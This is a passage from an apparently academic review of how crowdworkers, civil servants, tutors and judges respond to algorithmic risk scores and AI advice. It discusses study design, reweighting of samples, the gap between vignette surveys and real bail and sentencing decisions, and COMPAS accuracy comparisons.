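When the name made the advice fit a stereotype, citizens followed it 3.7 percentage points more often and civil servants 3.3 points less often. The evidence for the citizens' bias is fairly weak (p = 0.08, or 0.04 in the one-sided test that the researchers had planned). The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger, because chance would not easily produce a difference of 7 points with a margin of error of about 5.

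But those figures include advice from consultants. With the algorithm's advice alone, the name raised dismissals by 1 point among citizens and lowered them by about 3 among civil servants. These effects differ by about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the experiments don't show that citizens and civil servants differ in how they apply stereotypes to a decision aid.

A national scandal also came between the second and third experiments. The Dutch tax authority had flagged childcare benefit claims using an algorithm that took nationality into account, and officials had wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of these families were of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. A parliamentary report came out in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The civil servants answered the survey a few weeks later.

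Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also consider that civil servants may have learned on the job to resist prejudice, or may have been more careful to hide it because the survey came from a panel linked to the government.

The best evidence for the scandal's influence concerns trust in algorithms. Overall, civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% versus 8.6%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% versus 8.8%) and could be due to chance. The smaller gap fits the researchers' explanation, but people who keep up with government use of algorithms may distrust them for other reasons.

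The third experiment also differed in having no attention check and in always giving the lowest-scoring teacher the best written evaluation. In the earlier experiments, that teacher's evaluation was sometimes mixed. Asking a new sample of citizens the same questions in February 2021 would have separated the effect of the job from the effects of the scandal and these changes.

The comparison is also not really between laypeople and experts. The citizens were plausible decision-makers, since parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The civil servants came from ministries, municipalities and other bodies and had no special training in judging teachers.

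### Experienced people who resist good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 Prolific participants. Everyone learned what makes praise effective, such as crediting a student's effort, and then judged whether tutors' comments to students met the standard. Each person judged 20 comments without help and 80 with a verdict from the language model GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The researchers chose the comments so that the model was right about 80% of them. These are the error rates with no verdict on screen and with a verdict alone:

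| Errors | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Model right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Model wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Model wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Tutors went against a correct verdict in 20.6% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the Prolific participants. They also went against wrong verdicts more often, but because the model was right four times out of five, this gained them fewer correct answers than they lost by going against correct verdicts. The verdict raised the tutors' accuracy from 69.6% to 70.3% and the Prolific participants' from 71.4% to 74.2%, but both groups would have done better by copying the model every time.

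The tutors and the Prolific participants differed more clearly in how much they relied on the AI than in how much they benefited from it. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI help improved the two groups' accuracy (p = 0.34). It is also unclear how expert the tutors were. Without help, they did no better than the Prolific participants, and they were 22 years old on average, while the Prolific participants were 39. The tutors' resistance to the advice may have come from their age or from confidence in their training rather than from greater skill at the task.

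An experiment published in 2019 had already found resistance to advice among 70 people who worked in US national security. They and 301 Mechanical Turk workers guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts about business and world politics. After seeing advice, they could revise their answers. The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the crowdworkers did, whether it came from other people or from an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, the crowdworkers made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. But nearly all the professionals were men, and the two groups were competing for different prizes, so the groups differed in more than their jobs.

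More recent evidence from another kind of work is consistent with this. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while analysing data with an AI agent. The experts questioned the agent's output, while the novices tended to accept it.

The Catalan professionals don't fit this pattern, which is a reason not to treat it as a general rule. This may be because they were using a version of a tool they knew, on the kind of case they handle, while the security professionals saw advice from a forecasting tournament. None of these comparisons varied familiarity with the tool separately from expertise, so this explanation is a guess. Still, it suggests that how one profession responds to one tool doesn't reliably predict how another profession will respond to a different one.

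### Skill, occupation and pooled results

Professionals differ from crowdworkers in both skill and occupation, which may have different effects. To examine skill, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. In five of the datasets, the same people judged cases both with and without advice, so the researchers could divide participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The best and worst thirds did not differ systematically in how readily they took advice or how well they told good advice from bad.

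This suggests that being good at a task does not in itself make people resist advice. It is weaker evidence about occupation, because even the most accurate third of the people predicting rearrest were laypeople. Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI when it was right adopted its answer only 34% of the time, so professionals are not the only people who resist good advice.

Two of the datasets come close to a direct comparison. Ten doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy and 11 non-experts each judged 504 cases. Two or three unusual doctors could change the result, because a comparison between kinds of people depends more on the number of people than on the number of judgements.

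Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, so they have far more participants. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and recorded the type of participant in each. The type of participant made no significant difference to how much AI improved people's performance, and the researchers suggested that the field give the question less attention.

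The same team has since reached a different result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, and found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). The analysis excludes simple predictive models, including most risk scores of the kind courts use. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they tested many overlapping characteristics of the experiments.

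Neither analysis holds the task fixed. Suppose that crowdworkers mostly judge hotel reviews, where AI raises anyone's accuracy by 2 points, and that doctors mostly read scans, where it raises anyone's accuracy by 10 points. A meta-analysis would find that crowdworkers gain less, even though the two groups respond identically. Differences between tasks could also hide a difference between the groups, so the null result of 2024 is also inconclusive. In the tutoring study, both groups did the same task, and the crowdworkers gained slightly more.

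### Reweighting a sample

If people's responses depend on their experience, a researcher can try to correct for having the wrong mix of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk score moves novices' estimates by 20 points and experienced people's by 5. The average effect in any population is then

average effect = share of novices × 20 + share of experienced people × 5

If the effect is 20 points for novices and 5 points for everyone else, an online sample with 90% novices has an average effect of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points. In an agency where 10% of the staff are novices, the average is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points. A researcher who applied the online result to the agency would overstate the effect almost threefold, even though the experiment measured both groups' responses correctly.

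Reweighting fixes this by counting some participants more than others. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Here a novice gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and an experienced person gets 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The weighted average is 6.5 points, which is the correct average for the agency.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000, the 100 experienced people would account for 90% of the weight, so the estimate would be about as precise as one from 120 people recruited in the right proportions. A researcher who expects to reweight should recruit extra experienced people from the start.

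Reweighting also assumes that people in the sample respond like people of the same recorded type in the target population. The Dutch experiments show that this assumption can be doubtful. In the second experiment, 48% of the citizens were women, 49% were highly educated and their average age was 47.5, compared with 42%, 50% and 46.3 in the Dutch civil service. The citizens were closer to the civil service on all three measures than the civil servants in the third experiment were, of whom 28.5% were women and 71% were highly educated, with an average age of 55.

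Reweighting the citizens by sex, age and education would therefore have changed their result very little. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found no significant evidence that the effect of the teacher's name depended on any of these traits. Yet the civil servants responded to the name in the opposite way, and demographic weights could not have corrected for the reason, whether it was the job or the scandal.

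### When no crowdworker has the job

Reweighting also requires overlap, which means that the sample must include every kind of person found in the target population. If the invented online sample had no experienced people, their weight would be 0.9 ÷ 0, which has no value. The researcher would know only that

average effect in the agency = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × effect on experienced people

If experienced staff ignore the score, the answer is 2 points. If they respond like novices, it is 20. If they distrust the score enough to move 5 points away from it, the answer is −2.5. Recruiting another 100,000 novices would make the estimate of 20 more precise but would not narrow the range from −2.5 to 20.

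A researcher can fill the gap only with an assumption. One option is to assume that the most similar people available respond as professionals would, for instance by using criminology students in place of probation officers. Another is to extend a trend. Suppose the score moves workers with no relevant experience 20 points towards the advice, those with one year 18 points and those with two years 16. If the trend continues in a straight line, officials with 15 years' experience will move 10 points away from the advice. If the effect levels off after two years, they will move 16 points towards it. A researcher can't tell which prediction is right using only data from people with two years' experience or less.

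Some crowdworkers have relevant training, so a large enough search may find former social workers or law graduates whose training partly matches that of the professionals. Matching the professionals' powers and duties is much harder, because no former law student has those of a bail judge. Recruiting professionals directly, as in the vignette experiments with judges and radiologists, is better than giving a handful of crowdworkers very large statistical weights. However, the groups have to be larger than the Catalan ones, and the professionals who volunteer may not be typical of their colleagues.

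Some responses to an aid are open only to people who hold the job. Prison professionals told Portela and colleagues that when they fill in RisCanvi, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another to get the final score they think is right. An experiment that shows everyone a completed form can't measure how people influence the advice while filling in the form, however the researchers weight the answers.

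## Whether answering a survey resembles deciding a case

Surveying judges or prison staff reaches the people whose decisions researchers want to study, but gives them a different task from the one they do at work. A survey may ask a judge how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, when in court she has to decide whether to release him. Her answer doesn't affect whether anyone goes to jail, and she reads the case alone, without a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or a victim in the room. A researcher can remove one of these differences without removing the others. Asking for a decision instead of a prediction is easy, but only a court can supply real defendants and real consequences.

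### The objection to stand-ins

Lurie and Mulligan object that studies using crowdworkers in place of judges lack ecological validity, misframe the decision, and are ethically doubtful. Their argument about ecological validity starts from the studies' aim, which is to learn how people use an algorithm in the criminal courts. Researchers take care to copy the algorithm, but they replace the judge with someone who lacks a judge's education, training, professional identity and workplace, all of which affect how judges decide. Lurie and Mulligan conclude that what crowdworkers do is "almost certainly not what judges do in practice".

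Lurie and Mulligan's argument depends mostly on the claim that training and workplace affect judges' decisions, which they support with several kinds of evidence. Christin (2017) studied courts firsthand and found judges resisting risk tools, partly because the tools were opaque and came from private companies. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed research on judges and found that judges share many common biases but differ from laypeople in ways connected to their training. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores.

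The best reply comes from Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), who ran their own crowdworker study in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*. They write that they would not be surprised if judges produced largely the same qualitative results about risk predictions. This is a guess, but the few studies that directly compared professionals with crowdworkers don't contradict it, since they found no consistent difference. However, the reply only justifies using crowdworkers in place of judges to study predictions. Fogliato and colleagues think the bigger problem is that judges have to weigh much more than risk.

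### Predicting rearrest and passing sentence

Lurie and Mulligan's objection about framing concerns the same problem. They borrow the term "framing trap" from Selbst and colleagues (2019), who use it for technical work that fails to model the whole system in which a standard such as fairness must hold. Vignette studies present the score as a main criterion for the decision and then grade participants on how accurately they predict, a standard by which the Virginia judges' leniency would count as error.

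Fogliato and colleagues used the records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania to measure how much predictions differed from decisions. The state's guidelines base the recommended sentence mainly on an offence gravity score, which rates the most serious current charge, and a prior record score, which summarises earlier crimes. Judges may depart from the guidelines but must explain why in writing.

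The researchers looked at whether judges had incarcerated people, whether 531 crowdworkers predicted that people would be rearrested within three years, and whether a statistical model predicted it. For each of these outcomes they fitted an equation of the form

log(odds of the outcome) = a + b × prior record score + c × offence gravity score

The number c measures how much the gravity of the offence matters among people with the same prior record score. It was 0.49 for judges' decisions to incarcerate, 0.08 for the model's predictions and 0.05 for the crowdworkers' predictions. Each extra level of gravity therefore multiplied the odds of incarceration (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 1.63, but multiplied the odds that a crowdworker predicted rearrest by only 1.05.

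Over several levels, the difference becomes large. Suppose two people have the same prior record score, but their offences are five levels apart. The one with the lesser offence has a 30% chance of incarceration and a 30% chance that a crowdworker predicts rearrest. By these estimates, the other has an 83% chance of incarceration but only a 35% chance of a predicted rearrest.

Drug offences show the same thing without an equation:

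| People convicted of drug offences | Felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Judge incarcerated them | 68% | 21% |
| Police rearrested them | 47% | 45% |
| Crowdworkers predicted rearrest | 66% | 59% |
| Model predicted rearrest | 43% | 52% |

According to the paper's text, both the crowdworkers and the model predicted rearrest slightly more often for felonies, but according to its own figures, the model predicted it less often. Prison might have reduced rearrests in the felony group and hidden a difference in risk. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that it did, and argue that even if it did, the gap in incarceration would be too large for risk to explain.

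So even if a score changed judges' estimates of risk exactly as it changes crowdworkers', sentences might hardly change. Green and Chen's loan experiment found something similar within a single survey. The score sharply lowered estimates of risk, but rejections did not fall.

The Pennsylvania analysis compares the pattern of past sentences with the pattern of predictions, so it doesn't show how judges respond to a decision aid. It also covers sentencing, where the gap between predicting risk and deciding a case should be widest. Sentences are partly punishment for what someone has done, and Pennsylvania tells its judges to consider the gravity of the offence. Bail law often gives risk a larger role. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes. A study of risk predictions is therefore a better guide to bail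 than to sentencing, although judges setting bail don't always confine themselves to risk either.

Researchers can answer much of the framing objection by asking participants for decisions instead of predictions, as Green and Chen did in their third experiment. They could also print the sentencing guidelines in the vignette and require a written reason for departing from them. Crowdworkers would still be applying rules they had learned minutes earlier. The objection also applies to some analyses of field trials, because researchers who count every release that ends in a rearrest as an error also assume that the judge's job is to predict.

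### Judges on paper and judges in court

The most damaging evidence that Lurie and Mulligan cite is about judges rather than crowdworkers. For *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (1975), Ebbesen and Konecni had judges in San Diego set bail on paper, then sent observers to watch bail hearings in court.

For the paper part, a male college student approached 22 judges and said he was doing a survey for a social psychology class. The 18 who agreed each set bail in eight invented robbery cases, which the student said came from the city's trial archives. The cases varied in the prosecutor's bail request, the defence's bail request, whether the defendant had a felony record, and how strong his local ties were. Defendants with strong ties had a job and family in San Diego and had lived there for at least four years, while those with weak ties had arrived a month or two earlier,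 were unemployed, and had family in northern California.

Local ties affected the judges' answers most, followed by the prosecutor's request and then the felony record. The amount the defence asked for had no significant effect. Giving the most weight to local ties is a sensible way to set bail, since people with few ties to a city have less reason to stay and face trial.

The observers then recorded 106 real cases. In these, the prosecutor's request predicted the bail far better than anything else did. Ebbesen and Konecni concluded that ties and criminal record had no effect beyond what the lawyers' requests could explain. For a closer comparison, they picked out 63 cases in which the lawyers' requests, the record and the ties matched those used in the vignettes. The differences below are calculated from the average bail amounts printed in the paper, with equal weight for each combination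 of facts:

| Difference in bail | Vignettes | Matched real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local ties instead of strong | about $1,100 more | about $500 more |
| Felony record instead of none | about $600 more | almost none |
| Prosecutor's highest request instead of lowest | about $1,000 more | about $2,300 more |

The vignettes clearly gave a misleading picture of the court, but their contrast with real decisions is less stark than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that ties and criminal record did not affect real decisions at all. The matched cases do not settle whether this is true for ties. The estimated effect of ties is about half as large as in the vignettes and falls just short of statistical significance (p is between 0.05 and 0.10). With only 63 cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

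The sample has another weakness. Lurie and Mulligan describe the study as a comparison of the same judges on paper and in court, but it compares the vignette answers of all 18 judges with the hearings of only the five who were hearing bail cases while the observers were there. If those five happened to defer to prosecutors more than their colleagues did, part of the difference comes from the judges rather than the setting. Using only the five judges' vignette answers would have left just 40.

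The court data are also observational. A prosecutor's request might predict bail because the prosecutor and the judge react to the same facts, or because prosecutors learn to ask for what a judge usually grants. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) provides some evidence against the first explanation. It found that judges' bail decisions in two other courts followed those of the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and that those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. A shared reaction to the facts is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement in those courts, but the second explanation remains possible.

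The San Diego judges gave the prosecutor less weight on paper than in court, and Ebbesen and Konecni suspect that they wanted to look unbiased to an outsider. Missing information can't explain the difference, because the vignettes stated the prosecutor's request. Some judges also told the researchers that certain combinations of facts would never occur in a real hearing. And the vignettes were more complete than the court hearings, where in about 35% of cases nobody mentioned some major part of the information that the observers were there to record. Fear of blame, Albright's explanation for Kentucky, may matter too, but the study can't separate these explanations.

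The study involved no decision aid, is half a century old and covers one city, but it counts against vignettes given to judges as well as those given to crowdworkers. Replacing crowdworkers with judges, the obvious remedy for Lurie and Mulligan's complaint, would produce a survey like this one. The results suggest that judges answering vignettes may give too much weight to facts they think ought to matter. A survey could therefore overstate or understate the influence of a risk score, depending on whether judges think the score ought to matter, and they disagree about that.

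### Scores that help a judge explain a decision

In court, judges also use scores for purposes that a survey leaves out. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban criminal courts in the United States between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings in those courts. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

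Some of the uses judges described would be fairly easy to reproduce in a survey. One judge found the score most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, and a researcher could imitate this with a time limit. Other uses depend on an audience. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted to sometimes using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a victim wants the defendant locked up, Hall can point to the statute and the score. Judges in a southern county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that might put them in the next day's paper.

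In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and assess the case in moral terms. In one hearing, a public defender argued for release because the defendant had a low score. The judge interrupted to order detention, saying that the nature of the charge, a felony battery involving a high-capacity gun magazine, outweighed the score. So charges matter at bail too, though a judge may regard a weapon as a sign of danger that the score has missed.

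The usual measures of reliance can't detect when a judge uses a score to justify a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of rearrest, sees a score that puts it at 10%, and doesn't change her mind, so her weight on advice is zero. In a courtroom with an angry victim, she might have set high bail without the score, but with it she feels able to release the man. A survey would record no reliance even though the score changed the outcome. Conversely, a judge who has already decided to detain someone may quote a high score when announcing the decision, and anyone reading the transcript would think the score had persuaded her. A field trial avoids both mistakes because it compares what judges do with and without the score, whatever they believe or say about it.

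A vignette also leaves out the people who produce the score. Judges in the southern county were more sceptical of their tool than judges elsewhere, and they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. A survey that presents a score without the officer can't detect this kind of distrust.

Interviews also have weaknesses. Judges may not know how a score affects them, as Commissioner Hanson's misplaced confidence showed in Dane County. Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience and acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure the effect on release. Self-reports also vary between studies. Christin found that judges resisted scores, but 79% of judges in a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations.

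The interviews don't fully support Esthappan's conclusion that judges use scores to justify punitive decisions. In Hall's example, the score instead helped him defend leniency to a victim who wanted detention. Albright's work in Kentucky, published a year later, is also consistent with the idea that a recommendation can protect a lenient judge. The interviews are good evidence that judges use scores to defend their decisions in public, but they can't show whether this makes bail harsher or more lenient overall.

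### Laboratory behaviour and the wider world

Economists have argued for nearly twenty years about whether people behave in experiments as they do elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, set out the sceptical case. They are mainly concerned with games that measure generosity and fairness, and they describe a person's satisfaction with an action as

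U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action and v is how much money is at stake. W is the satisfaction the person gets from the money, and M is the moral comfort or discomfort of acting that way. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely other people are watching. An experiment changes the stakes and the scrutiny, so the same person may act differently in a laboratory than outside it. Levitt and List name five influences on behaviour in the laboratory besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

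Their main evidence comes from List's study of sports-card dealers, which Falk and Heckman also discuss. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even when they could have cheated. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. There, higher offers brought little or no improvement in quality unless the buyer could get the card graded and might come back. Both tests used the same group of dealers, so the difference can't come from comparing dealers with students.

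Another experiment varied scrutiny within the laboratory. Participants could share $10 with a stranger, and 22 of 48 gave away at least $3. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. People can also give differently in the laboratory than outside it. In a study by Benz and Meier (2006), people who had never donated to certain charities gave them 60% of the money they received in the experiment.

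Levitt and List expect people to behave better in a laboratory because someone is watching them. This prediction doesn't apply directly to bail, because the audience is usually larger in court than in a study. Nobody will hold a crowdworker's answer against her, while a judge announces a decision in front of lawyers and sometimes reporters. The San Diego judges had a student as their audience when they decided cases on paper, and people they worked with when they decided cases in court. Who is watching, and what they would disapprove of, may matter more than the amount of scrutiny. Levitt and List's model can account for this because it includes norms, but it can't be used to make a prediction until someone works out which norms apply.

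Colin Camerer, another economist, published a reply in 2011. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), he took Levitt and List to be critical of laboratory experiments and defended them on several grounds, including that results from the laboratory and the field often agree. Camerer relies on cases in which the two settings gave similar results, while Levitt and List collect cases in which something important changed between them, such as whether the dealers knew that researchers were watching. By Falk and Heckman's reasoning, both kinds of evidence can be sound.

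For decision aids, then, how closely a vignette matches the court matters more than whether laboratory results generalise overall. The San Diego study matched 63 real cases to its vignettes on the lawyers' requests, the record and local ties, but not on the audience or the consequences. Some of its results still carried over. For example, the defence lawyer's request made little difference in either setting. A fairer test of Camerer's view would add the missing conditions one at a time, perhaps by telling half the judges that a victim or a newspaper would read their decisions.

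Leaving something out of a vignette also doesn't hold it constant. *Field experiments* (2004) argues that what looks like control in a laboratory may be a loss of control if it is artificial to the person or the task. Levitt and List give an example from research in 15 small communities. Members of one group, the Orma, recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as their *harambee*, a local collection for things like a school or a road, and gave generously. The researchers had kept the rules almost identical everywhere, but the players brought their own context. Similarly, a judge who reads a vignette with no prosecutor in it may picture the one she works with, who will differ from judge to judge. Researchers would have more control if they stated what the prosecutor had asked for, as Ebbesen and Konecni did.

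The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. In a footnote, Levitt and List accept that generalising may not matter when an experiment tests a general theory, and that an artificial setting can make such a test cleaner. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) argues that it is wrong to treat the enthusiasm for field experiments as a rejection of lab experiments.

### The ethics of a cheaper study

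Lurie and Mulligan object on ethical grounds that crowdworker studies may mislead policymakers about tools that affect people's lives, disproportionately those of people of colour. They compare these studies to drug trials that recruited only men because including women was more complicated. They also see value in the difficulty of getting access to professionals, because researchers who want doctors to take part have to convince them that the work is worthwhile, which acts as a check on its quality. They fear that skipping that step suggests judges and defendants are not worth the expense of better research.

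The comparison with drug trials is a strong argument against citing a crowdworker study as proof that a risk score is safe to use in court. It is a weaker argument against a study that reports a possible fault, since a false alarm wastes only some time and money. Much of the ethical objection therefore depends on whether the studies are informative and how people use them, which Lurie and Mulligan's other two objections already address.

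Their point about access is more independent, but access is an unreliable check because an institution that can refuse researchers may turn away the ones most likely to embarrass it. Professionals' cooperation doesn't guarantee a valid result either. The San Diego judges accepted the student's task as reasonable and considered each case carefully, but the prosecutor's influence on their answers was less than half of what it appeared to be in the matched court cases.

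## How much control crowdworker studies really have

Crowdworker studies give up real defendants and real consequences in return for control. Research on predicting reoffending is useful for judging the value of that control because several teams have run nearly the same task with different settings.

### Laypeople against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether people could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts use, so they didn't show workers the score. Mechanical Turk workers read a defendant's sex, age and criminal history and answered yes or no to whether the person would reoffend within two years. Each worker judged 50 of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority vote counted as the crowd's answer.

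Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the crowd was right in 67% of cases and COMPAS in 65.2%, a gap small enough to be chance. COMPAS draws on 137 pieces of information, while the workers had seven. Dressel said the findings, together with earlier work, "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of predicting recidivism". If untrained people predict as well as a score, a court has little reason to show a judge the score.

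A court has one judge per hearing, though, and single workers did worse than the crowd. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) shows from the same data that individual workers were right 62% of the time on average, with a range of 38% to 80%. Bansak's main criticism is that accuracy is a poor measure. It reflects only which side of 50% a prediction falls on, while a judge needs to know whether a defendant's risk is 55% or 95%.

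To check this, Bansak treated the share of the 20 workers who said yes as the crowd's estimate of risk, and averaged the squared errors:

average of (estimate − outcome)²

The crowd scored 0.240, where lower is better. Giving every defendant the same estimate of 48%, the share who reoffended, would have scored 0.250, so by this measure the crowd could barely tell who was more likely to reoffend. Two statistical models that Bansak fitted to the same seven facts did significantly better than the crowd.

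The test is a little unfair to the workers. If all 20 think a defendant's risk is 60%, all 20 will say yes, and the crowd's estimate becomes 100%. Some of the overconfidence that Bansak found may therefore come from asking a yes-or-no question. Bansak accepts that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities, and does not try to defend COMPAS itself.

### What the match depended on

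Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked 645 workers for percentages instead. They first repeated the original task and got nearly the original result. Then they changed three things about it: whether workers learned the outcome after each case, how common reoffending was, and how much the workers knew about each person. These are the shares of right answers for the Broward County defendants, counting any estimate above 50% as a yes:

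| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | New violent arrest (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers told each outcome | 64% | 83% |
| Workers not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Model fitted by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |

With violent crime, the workers fell far behind. They had been told repeatedly that only 11% of these defendants were arrested for a violent crime, but without feedback they still got 40% of cases wrong. At most 11 of those 40 points can be violent arrests they failed to predict, so for at least 29 defendants in every 100 they predicted a violent arrest that never came. Workers who saw outcomes corrected this as they went along. (Their figures use only the last ten of the 50 cases, after they had had time to learn.)

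Anyone could have matched the 89% by predicting no violent arrests at all, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and models ranked defendants from most to least risky. They used two other sets of records, which covered things like work and drug use and included scores from a different risk tool. In one set, 9% of people on probation returned to prison. The half that workers ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The tool's riskiest half contained 74%, and a new statistical model's contained 80%.

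Those workers had read a fuller description of each person. Workers given only age, sex and past arrests had ranked people about as well as the tools did. The extra information improved the models but mostly didn't help the workers, though it didn't confuse them either.

Other researchers could reproduce Dressel and Farid's result, but the experiment's settings favoured the workers. Judges, by contrast, rarely learn what happened to the people they release, they read long files, and many of the outcomes they worry about are rare. The experiment was well controlled, but the conclusion about "the entire effort" went well beyond what one combination of settings could support.

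Dressel responded, in a quote in Yale Scientific, that accuracy below 70% is still "really low" when mistakes have such serious consequences. That is a fair complaint about risk scores, but it would be just as fair if laypeople had done much worse than COMPAS.

Feedback helped workers in Lin and colleagues' study but made those in Green and Chen's bail task less accurate. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. Green and Chen used a formula that penalised the extreme estimates that feedback encouraged. A simple count of right answers would not penalise a worker for lowering an estimate from 30% to 0%, because both count as a no.

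### A percentage or a yes

Lin and colleagues turned percentages into yes-or-no answers by assuming that anyone who puts the risk above 50% would say yes. Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption in a survey experiment, in the same paper where they used Pennsylvania records to show how far sentences depart from predictions of rearrest. For each of 40 people, their 531 workers estimated the chance of rearrest within three years and also said whether they thought it had happened.

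Workers' yes-or-no predictions often disagreed with their probability estimates. They predicted rearrest in 26% of the cases where they had put the chance below 50%, and in 44% of those where they had put it between 40% and 49%. Only about a third of workers always used 50% as their cutoff. Most had no other fixed cutoff either, so researchers can't fix the conversion from estimates to predictions by choosing a better one.

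How a study obtains yes-or-no predictions can change the error rates it reports. When Fogliato and colleagues converted workers' percentage estimates into predictions using a 50% cutoff, the workers wrongly predicted rearrest for 41% of the people who were not rearrested. When they used the workers' own yes-or-no answers, the figure was 49%, while the share of rearrests that workers missed fell from 40% to 32%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would not notice these differences.

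Measured reliance depends on the question even more. About half of the workers answered first, then saw a model's estimate of the risk and could revise. Here are four ways to describe what these same people did:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight on advice, from the percentages | 0.37 |
| Yes-or-no answers that changed | 10.2% |
| Rise in agreement with the model's yes or no | 3.7 points |
| Cases in which workers said they had revised their percentage | 59% |

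The first row suggests that the model had a lot of influence and the third that it had almost none. One reason for the gap is that workers saw the model's percentage but never a yes or no from it. A worker who says yes at 45% would see a score of 45% as support for a yes, though the researchers count it as advice to say no. Workers who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer half the time when it predicted rearrest and only 15% of the time when it predicted no rearrest. A study that showed workers the model's yes or no might have found much more agreement.

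### Seeing the score before or after answering

The other half of the workers saw the score from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found that their final estimates were 16.1 percentage points from the score on average, compared with 13.3 points for workers who answered before seeing it. Psychologists would expect the opposite, because people who see a number first tend to anchor on it, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little.

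The paper reports this as an absence of anchoring, but a score shown at the outset still had some effect. The workers who answered before seeing the score were initially 18.8 points away from it. Because workers were assigned to groups at random, the others would presumably have been about as far away without a score. Showing it at the outset therefore brought people about 2.7 points closer. Showing it after a first answer brought them 5.5 points closer, so by this measure asking for an answer first doubled reliance on the score.

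It isn't clear why. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who have already given their own answer feel freer to accept the model's, while people who see the score at once want to show that they aren't just copying it. Workers may also take a second chance to answer as a hint that they should change something. Nearly all of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first answer before showing advice. Only four showed the advice from the start, as courts usually do, and some studies did both. If the pattern holds elsewhere, most of these studies overstate how much a score that is already in the file would influence people's decisions.

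The order made no difference to accuracy, which was 57.4% in one group and 57.6% in the other. Green and Chen had found that answering first improved predictions. The two experiments used different defendants, outcomes and measures of accuracy, and either result may be atypical.

### A racial gap that did not return

Fogliato and colleagues also looked for the effect that gave Green and Chen's first paper its title, in which a high score raised estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. They measured the score's influence both against each worker's own first answer and against the average answer of workers who had not seen the score. Neither comparison showed a stronger influence for black defendants.

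This is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems. Fogliato and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a result as significant only if p was below 0.001, which is very strict. Green and Chen's original result had a p-value of 0.003 at best, so the same result in the new data would also have counted as no evidence of an effect. The models differed too. Fogliato and colleagues' model used each person's race as an input, and they chose it partly because its estimates were equally reliable for black and white offenders. The gap had already varied widely between Green and Chen's displays, and the new result adds a setting in which it was too small to detect.

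### Paying for good answers

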